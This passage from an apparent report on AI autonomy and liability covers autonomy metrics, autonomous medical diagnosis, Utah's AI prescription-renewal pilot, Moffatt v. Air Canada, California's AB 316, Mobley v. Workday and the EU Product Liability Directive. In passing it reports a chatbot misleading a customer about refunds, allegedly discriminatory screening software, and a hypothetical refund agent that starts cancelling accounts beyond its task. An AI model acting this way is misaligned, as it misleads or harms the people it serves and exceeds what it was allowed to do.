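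The table uses invented figures for 1,000 drive-through orders, first with remote workers and then without them. In the first version, remote workers enter 700 orders and the software handles the other 300. Restaurant staff take over a total of 150 orders, including 20 from the software. The software therefore completes 280 orders and gets 14 wrong. People complete the other 720 and get 16 wrong. In the second version, the software passes 150 orders to restaurant staff, who get them all right. It completes the other 850 and gets 85 wrong.

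| What the rate measures | With remote workers | Without remote workers |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in which restaurant staff did not step in | 85% | 85% |
| Orders nobody touched, as a share of those not entered by remote workers | 93% | 85% |
| Orders nobody touched, as a share of all orders | 28% | 85% |
| Orders nobody touched that were also right, as a share of all orders | 26.6% | 76.5% |
| Orders that were right, whoever completed them | 97% | 91.5% |

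The first row shows Presto's non-intervention rate, which is the same for both versions even though the software completes three times as many orders by itself in the second. This rate would come much closer to measuring autonomy if no remote workers were left. The second row shows the result if a company excludes the cases that people handled, perhaps by calling them exceptions. The software then appears to complete 93% of orders by itself, when the true figure is 28%.

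The third row is the autonomy rate, which a company should publish together with the last two rows. A high rate may mean only that nobody is catching the mistakes. In this example, the version with the much higher rate also makes almost three times as many mistakes (85 compared with 30). Customers correct some of these at the window, so a company that relies only on the software's records will probably miss mistakes. To measure them, it needs complaints, refunds or a check of sampled recordings.

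The company should also give the period, version and locations that the figure covers. Presto's disclosure in November 2023 was misleading because it gave the rate for a few test sites without saying so. An average across the test and original versions would also have hidden the difference between them. If a quarter of orders had gone through the test version and the rest through the original, the average would have shown remote workers entering 92.5% of orders, which was not the rate for either version. A company should say who measured the figure and, if the numbers come from a supplier, check a sample itself.

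A definition of autonomy should also say how it treats human checks made after the system has acted. The system handles an order autonomously if an employee only reviews a sample of finished orders the next day, but not if an employee must approve the order before the kitchen sees it, even if approval takes one second. By this definition, the university's security agent had an autonomy rate of zero, because an analyst decided every ticket.

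The software in the Swedish screening trial also completed no cases without a human, because a radiologist read every mammogram, but it still cut the number of readings by 44%. A vendor can therefore describe a useful product accurately, without calling it autonomous, by reporting how many minutes of human work each case needs, including work by the vendor's own staff. Presto's investors would have learned more about the company's costs from that figure than from any of the rates it published.

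## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

A clinic that uses LumineticsCore can diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a specialist looking at the images. The disease, a common cause of blindness, is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The software reached the American market in 2018 as IDx-DR, and its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses. Utah has since let a company called Doctronic test an AI agent that renews prescriptions, with doctors reviewing less as cases accumulate.

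### What LumineticsCore decides

A member of the clinic's staff, who needs only brief training, photographs both of the patient's retinas. If the images are clear enough, the software reports whether it detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If it did, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it didn't, the clinic should test the patient again in 12 months. A family doctor usually can't interpret these images, so nobody at the clinic can check the result.

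Other people still have to book the specialist, choose a treatment and look for other eye diseases such as glaucoma. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and advised against using it in pregnancy, when the disease can progress quickly. The clinic has to choose suitable patients, take usable photographs and make sure that a referral leads to an appointment.

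The FDA relied on a trial that Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published in 2018. They recruited 900 people at ten primary care sites and had complete results for 819. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers judged the software against those grades. Of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, the software detected 173 (87.4%) and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%) and referred 65 unnecessarily. Both rates exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for the detection rate extended down to about 82%.

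About one in 23 of the people the software cleared had the disease. Screening with the software is still a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination that year. The trial did not test whether patients kept their sight, and its figures apply to the 2018 version.

### What the maker accepts

In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Danny Tobey and Danton Char set out the company's position that the creators of an autonomous system should assume liability for harm that its diagnosis causes, provided that the clinic uses it properly and for its authorised purpose. On this view, the company is responsible if the software clears a suitable patient by mistake, and the clinic if it tests a pregnant woman or loses the result. The company has also said that it carries malpractice insurance.

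The company's promise is less clear about ordinary missed cases. Software that misses 25 cases in 198 is performing as the FDA expected, and a human specialist who misses a case isn't always negligent either. If the company only agrees to take the doctor's place as defendant, some of those 25 patients would still lose their claims. A promise to compensate every patient whom the software wrongly clears would protect them much better, but the company's published position does not clearly go that far. The company's promise is also voluntary, so a clinic that wants to rely on it needs it in the contract.

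### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that doctors use to bill for their work. An appendix to these codes sorts medical software into three categories.

| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without drawing conclusions | Interprets the data and reports | Marks on a mammogram |
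| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce a medically meaningful output | Interprets the output and reports | A cancer risk score |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches its own conclusion | Takes no part in reaching the conclusion | LumineticsCore |

The appendix further divides autonomous software by how much a doctor must do before the software's conclusion takes effect. LumineticsCore recommends a referral, which somebody still has to arrange, while an agent that sends a prescription renewal straight to a pharmacy acts on its own conclusion.

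In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Under the policy, developers must accept this liability by carrying suitable insurance and including it in their agreements with users. If an organisation requires doctors to use a system and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the policy assigns liability to the organisation. The policy does not bind courts, and the AMA is not neutral because it represents doctors, who would otherwise be liable.

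### How Utah's prescription pilot works

A 2024 Utah law lets a state office suspend particular rules for companies testing AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's agent to renew prescriptions. The permission lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

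A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

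The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The original list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

### Review that tapers

The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases.

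| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Published accounts disagree about these rules. *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health, reports that doctors must approve the first 250 decisions in each drug category, which would mean 2,250 decisions across the nine categories listed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors review a 10% sample in the second phase. The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total and requires doctors to review every renewal in the second phase.

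Tapering doctors' review makes sense if early cases show how reliable the agent is, because doctors can then spend their time on other work. But 250 patients across 192 drugs average little more than one patient per drug, and since common drugs will dominate, doctors may never review a renewal of some of the others. So few cases also can't rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm and each patient renewed one drug, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of seeing none among all 1,250.

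The third phase is weaker still. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes two dangerous mistakes. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 19%. Pharmacists and patients may report mistakes that the sample misses. Reviewers would use the same hours better by checking all renewals of the riskiest drugs and few of the rest.

The agreement also names the measures the company must report, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for them. Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the second phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The department can therefore hold the company back even after it reaches the required patient counts. A doctor still had to approve every renewal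 in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Public descriptions presented Utah's AI renewal system as autonomous while doctors were still approving the renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* called Utah the first state to evaluate "autonomous AI" for renewals, and Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that the system worked without human oversight. Unlike Presto, Utah published the terms, so anyone could check the doctors' role.

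### The first five months

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the agent's decisions in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports the results as percentages, which would give the following numbers for every 1,000 requests.

| Agent's decision | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | about 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second would renew | about 43 |
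| | Neither doctor would renew on the information given | about 22 |
| Do not renew yet (280) | Doctor agreed | about 193 |
| | Doctor thought the agent overly cautious | about 87 |

Counting second opinions, Doctronic can say that at least one doctor supported 97% of the recommended renewals. This measure is generous because a second doctor examined only the cases in which the first had doubts, and might also have had doubts about some of the 655 agreed cases. The doctors also judged each case on the information that the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a recent hospital stay and the patient didn't mention it, a reviewer reading the transcript would have had no reason to object. By contrast, an analyst at the university's security centre could see from a screenshot that the agent there had searched the wrong log.

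Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help patients like the 87 it held up needlessly, but it would probably also let through some like the 193 it was right to stop. The agreement does not specify that the count of 250 patients restarts after such a change, although the earlier reviews would have covered a different version of the system.

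About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. Doctors could stop a bad renewal during this period, so these findings provide little evidence of how safe the agent would be alone. The state has begun an independent evaluation of the data.

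### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, having learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. They also argued that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. That reason holds only for the first phase, but the board's argument applies mostly to the later ones.

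Other medical groups, including the American College of Physicians (2026), have asked for stronger safeguards. In an interview quoted in *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, worried that AI might move on from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. LumineticsCore, an AI diagnostic test, had already been on the market for eight years, and the AMA maintains a billing code for it.

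The larger difference between the two products is the evidence their makers had to produce. Digital Diagnostics ran a trial against an independent answer key before the FDA authorised its software. Doctronic's proposal cited a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study did not test whether somebody should stay on a drug they have taken for years. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

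The state partly accepted the doctors' concern about information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts shows only which drugs a patient has received, whereas a full medical record also contains test results, diagnoses and doctors' notes. But it advises against requiring access to the full record. An estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and pharmacists in the state may already issue an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Doctronic would instead have to recommend that patients share their record or have a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why.

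The memorandum argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. But it also proposes removing flecainide, requiring current laboratory results for anyone renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and requiring a blood test for anyone renewing chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure drug. These proposals suggest that the original list was riskier than the memorandum assumes. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, later listed the removal of one drug and better requirements for medical records among the improvements.

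### Insurance and the small print

When the pilot launched, Politico reported that Doctronic had a malpractice policy covering its AI, which would hold the system to the same responsibility as a doctor. The company's agreement with the state does not require such insurance. It preserves an injured patient's legal claims against the company and requires Doctronic to protect the state from claims.

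According to the memorandum, however, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also excluded liability for harm from delayed care and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who suffered a stroke after a wrongly handled renewal might therefore have had to challenge these terms before an insurer paid anything. Courts don't always enforce such terms, but the terms can discourage a patient from suing or lower a settlement.

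The state office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. In May 2026, about five months after patients began using the service, it proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and stopping the company from applying the cap or the denial of a doctor–patient relationship to renewals. The state's later slides mention updated terms "to clarify liability". Because regulators took months to propose these changes, a deployer should read a vendor's terms before relying on its public statements.

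The agreement protects doctors more directly. Utah's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. For discipline, this is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone. Patients can still sue the doctor, and the protection may not cover a doctor who reviewed and approved the renewal in the first phase, because that doctor was more than the named prescriber.

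### Liability that follows the decision

Both arrangements rest on the argument that whoever makes a decision should answer for it. A family doctor who receives a negative result from LumineticsCore has no practical way to tell if it is wrong. If the law held that doctor liable, the only protection would be to send every patient to a specialist, and the clinic would gain nothing from the software. The vendor, by contrast, sees results from many clinics, can correct a fault for all of them at once, and can include the cost of claims in its price.

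The argument for vendor liability is much weaker when a doctor sees the case. The radiologists in the Swedish trial had the images and could overrule the software, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for their own reading, although the mock jurors were probably too harsh on radiologists who overruled a correct flag. Even when no doctor sees the case, the clinic chose the product, the patients it is used on and the staff who use it. Making the vendor liable for the diagnosis need not excuse the clinic for those choices.

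**Failed referrals.** Most of the harm may come after the decision. If half of the 173 people whom LumineticsCore correctly flagged in its trial never saw a specialist, about 87 would go without care, compared with the 25 whom the software missed. The maker's promise covers only the 25. A clinic that forgot to send the referral may be negligent, but if it sent the referral and the nearest specialist had no appointment for six months, perhaps nobody is. A contract can at least settle who books the appointment and who checks that the patient went.

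In Utah, the company that runs the agent also supplies the doctors who take its difficult cases, so it is harder for them to blame each other. A delay after the handover can still harm the patient, for instance if the doctor wants a blood test and the pills run out before it is done. The exclusion for delayed care in Doctronic's terms was aimed at this kind of harm.

**Vendors that can't pay.** A vendor's promise to accept liability is useful only to the extent that the vendor can pay. An error in one rule can injure many patients at once, unlike most mistakes by a single doctor. If a vendor had $3 million of insurance and a faulty rule injured 20 patients with claims of $500,000 each, the policy would cover less than a third of the $10 million. Patients may also sue years later, when a start-up has closed and its policy has lapsed. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient "financial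 resources" but names no amount. A regulator could set a minimum and require insurance that continues after the pilot ends. It could also make the deployer pay whatever the vendor can't, which would give clinics a reason to check a vendor's finances before signing.

If vendors are responsible for autonomous software and doctors for assistive software, a vendor can reduce its liability by calling its product assistive and requiring a doctor's signature. That doctor may have no more time or information than Cigna's medical directors had. Billing can create the opposite incentive, because software must count as autonomous to qualify for the code that LumineticsCore uses. The vendor's label is therefore weak evidence of who made the decision. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spend on each case, what they can see and how many planted errors they catch.

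Doctronic's agent would change category during its pilot without any change to the software. It is roughly augmentative while a doctor approves each renewal, and autonomous once doctors review only a sample. The agreement describes how review changes between phases but not whether the company's share of liability grows as doctors review less. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes clinical pilots that Utah has approved since, including a second one for prescription renewals, which also start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work and reduce that review later. Their agreements could state that the vendor's insurance pays first, starting with the first renewal that no doctor sees in advance.

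## "The AI acted on its own" as a legal defence

Digital Diagnostics offered to take responsibility for its software's diagnoses. A company that has made no such offer might argue that the software made the mistake by itself and that nobody else is responsible. Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute over two plane tickets and lost. California has since banned the defence in civil cases. A company can still dispute whether its software caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was more at fault. The answers depend heavily on how people and software divided the work.

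### A chatbot's promise of a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days later. In February, after further emails from Moffatt, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

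Moffatt took the dispute to a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording was his reading of the argument, although a news report reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) attributed it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was broader and odder, since it would also have excused the company for whatever its human employees told customers.

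Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service, the chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers wrote that it "makes no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot." Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt also lost money, because they would not have flown at short notice if they had known they would pay the full fare.

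Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the full and reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Two calculations in the decision are each wrong by C$10 to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the damages should have been C$670.88. Readers can find these errors quickly because Rivers published every figure rather than only the total.

Many lawyers cite the case, but it carries little authority. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court and that its rulings don't bind courts. Steve Hedley, a legal academic in Ireland, told colleagues that the ruling was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Neither side had a lawyer, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The decision was also a small legal step, because the law already held companies liable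 for automated tools that followed a fixed program (Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

Rivers's reasoning is weakest on whether the airline was careless. He had no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and he inferred a lack of care mainly from the airline's failure to explain itself. An airline that could show it had tested the chatbot on hundreds of questions about fares and corrected the mistakes would have had a much better defence, based on its own conduct rather than the chatbot's.

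### California's ban, clause by clause

California's AB 316 preserves that distinction. Supporters used Moffatt's case to argue for the law, which the governor approved in October 2025. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) adds one section with three subdivisions to the state's Civil Code.

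Subdivision (a) of AB 316 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists examples ranging from search engines to the most advanced models. Cigna's table of diagnoses and procedures probably falls outside the definition because it does not infer outputs from its input, but Cigna would have little basis for claiming that the table acted autonomously anyway.

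Subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that a plaintiff alleges caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The three verbs cover the company that trained the model, the vendor that built a product on it and the organisation that used the product. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a commentary for companies that deploy AI, notes that a deployer can't use the argument even if it had little insight into how the vendor's model worked.

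Under subdivision (c), a defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The table applies the text to arguments a company might make. Its readings are the most natural ones, not settled law, because no reported ruling appears to have applied the section yet.

| What the company argues | Is the argument allowed? |
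|---|---|
| The AI made this decision by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
| The customer would have suffered the same loss without the AI | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| No reasonable test would have revealed this behaviour | Probably, as evidence about foreseeability |
| Our customer switched off the safety check | Yes, as evidence about another company's fault |
| The AI should bear 40% of the blame | Probably not, because an AI is not a "person or entity" |

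The last row matters when a jury divides fault, as the Florida jury did when it held Tesla 33% responsible for a crash. A California jury can divide fault among a driver, a deployer and a vendor, but it probably can't assign any to the software, because nobody would pay that share.

The law gives injured people no new right to sue. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing claim, such as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting loss. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the bill did not make any case easier to prove.

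#### What supporters and opponents said

The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the courts would take too long to settle the question. It said they had needed 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. The bill's author, Assemblymember Krell, argued that companies would vet AI products more carefully if they knew they could not blame the AI later.

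TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that banning this defence would impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. It said the bill only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that probably would not succeed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also knew of no defendant who had used it successfully.

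Chamber of Progress, another industry group, said the bill "puts the cart before the horse" because it barred a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs may sue. The criticism has some merit, since AB 316 doesn't address whether software counts as a product, which matters much more to injured people. But the law doesn't make that question harder to answer later, and if the defence was hopeless anyway, companies lose little from the ban.

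TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce raised a more precise objection in the Senate. They feared that judges would read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate committee answered that defendants could still present such evidence. Subdivision (c) of the final law, which was not in the version the committee analysed, names the same three subjects, so the law now seems to include the assurance the opponents wanted.

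#### The gap left by foreseeability

In an earlier analysis, a committee expected defendants to argue that their AI had "acted unforeseeably" and described this as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final text, however, expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A lawyer may therefore be able to replace the banned argument, "the AI did this on its own", with "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do this".

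The two arguments differ because the second depends on what the company knew and did. If an agent that handles refunds starts cancelling accounts, a court can ask whether the vendor had seen this in testing, whether other users had complained and why the agent had permission to cancel anything. A company with good answers may deserve to win, but one that never tested the agent can't sensibly call the behaviour unpredictable, since it didn't try to predict it.

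The foreseeability defence may also weaken as more incidents become public. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. After a year of news about agents that exceeded their limits, a deployer would struggle to persuade a jury that it had never considered this possibility. In the United States Senate, a bipartisan group has called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when somebody misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

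AB 316 also offers little help with claims that require intent, such as fraud. Daniel Gervais and John Nay address these in a white paper described in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. They point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and argue that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it without making the agent a legal person. They suggest looking at five things:

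- how far the agent departed from what a person directed it to do
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to rely on it
- whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did
- how risky the setting was

No court has to use this list. But every item except the second directs attention to choices that a vendor or deployer made.

### Workday and the claim that software decides nothing

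Workday, an American company whose software handles job applications for other employers, has argued the opposite. It told The Spokesman-Review that its AI tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). By that argument, the employers who use the software should answer for any discrimination.

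Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer rejected him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, which suggests that no person had read it. Mobley relies mainly on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

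Federal employment law applies to employers and their agents, in the legal sense of those who act on their behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether Workday could be such an agent. She relied on older cases, including one from 1984 described in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Under those cases, an agent may itself be liable if an employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform.

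Lin contrasted Workday with spreadsheets and email, as the law firm Seyfarth explains. A recruiter who rejects somebody by email has not delegated the rejection to the email program. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did not simply apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way". If he can prove this, Workday was carrying out part of the hiring. Lin rejected his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

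#### Recommending without rejecting

Workday then argued that its software can't reject anyone unless the employer takes part in some way. Its Candidate Skills Match tool extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, compares them and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch the tool off or ignore its results. Lin answered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically.

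Workday argued that a company is responsible only if its software acts, but Lin's reasoning also covers software that reaches a verdict or recommends an action. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability just by leaving the final action to a customer. The European court treated SCHUFA's credit scores similarly, though Lin's ruling comes from employment law and doesn't automatically apply to other kinds of decision.

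The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminated. It will need evidence of what the software recommended and, to assess Workday's point about control, of what recruiters did with the recommendations. The grades made little difference if recruiters interviewed as many "low" candidates as "strong" ones, but recruiters had control in name only if they almost never opened a "low" application.

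#### The state of the case

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his age claim. For this, he needed only plausible allegations, not proof. Workday had suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that its size was no reason to withhold notice, since Mobley had plausibly accused the company of discriminating on that scale.

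The case has since produced several rulings, not all of them about AI. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment law commentator Bussing argues that a March 2026 order changed much less than articles about it suggested. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere agree, but Lin does not. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still win the age claim on appeal for reasons unrelated to its software.

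A June 2026 ruling matters more for vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's own discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also held that such a vendor is liable for its own part in the hiring, even if its customer is not liable. An applicant could therefore sue the vendor without first proving a case against each employer.

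In another June ruling, the court held that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney–client privilege protects the data. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but a company that withholds test results as privileged usually can't rely on them later to show that it was careful. A vendor that expects to need such evidence should plan some tests it is willing to publish.

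The applicants asked the court in September to let them sue as a class over age, sex, disability and race, saying that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex (Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants' main argument is that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so one trial can decide whether it was discriminatory. In the latest reported step, on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff (2026), in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

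Workday's argument is stronger now than it was in 2025, when the judge only had to find the allegations plausible. Employers probably differ in how much they rely on the grades. But if those differences defeat the class, a vendor whose customers supervise its software unevenly would be safer from lawsuits than one whose customers all follow the software's grades, even if both sell the same biased product.

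### The EU's Product Liability Directive

American courts haven't resolved whether AI software is a product. In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge let design-defect claims proceed without deciding that question, and the parties later settled, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does treat software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which never made clear whether they covered software.

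Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court judges whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. It considers how the manufacturer presented the product and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A vendor therefore gains nothing by arguing that its system changed its own behaviour. The vendor also generally can't escape liability for a defect that appeared after the sale if a software update under its control caused it.

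The directive makes evidence easier to obtain. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The nearest equivalent to the Californian foreseeability argument is a defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder to establish than reasonable care, because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the manufacturer knew. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

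The directive's main limit is the type of harm it covers, which is death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used it. A patient harmed by a wrongly renewed prescription could use it, and the vendor couldn't cap the damages by contract, as Doctronic tried to do in its terms.

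The liability falls mainly on the manufacturer. A hospital or insurer that only uses the software isn't a manufacturer, but it can become one if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. A deployer that gives an agent new tools and permissions should find out whether this makes it a manufacturer.

### Contracts and insurance

A deployer that pays an injured customer will usually try to recover the money from the vendor, and the result depends on their contract. Mondaq's commentary on AB 316 advises companies to review their indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims), limitations of liability (caps on what one side can owe) and warranties (promises about the product). It also recommends keeping records of tests, monitoring and human oversight, since these support the defences the law still allows.

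The terms of a vendor's contract can cancel each other out. A vendor may promise to cover all claims that its agent causes but cap its total liability at a year's fees. It may also require the customer to review every output. If the customer's staff approve hundreds a day, the vendor can argue that the customer broke the contract, even though both sides knew from the start that nobody could review that many properly.

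Insurance may not cover a deployer's liability for what its agent does. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and directors' decisions. Other insurers do cover AI, as with Doctronic's malpractice policy. A deployer's coverage therefore depends on the wording of its own policy, including whether an exclusion applies when an employee approved what the agent did.

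### A cancelled policy

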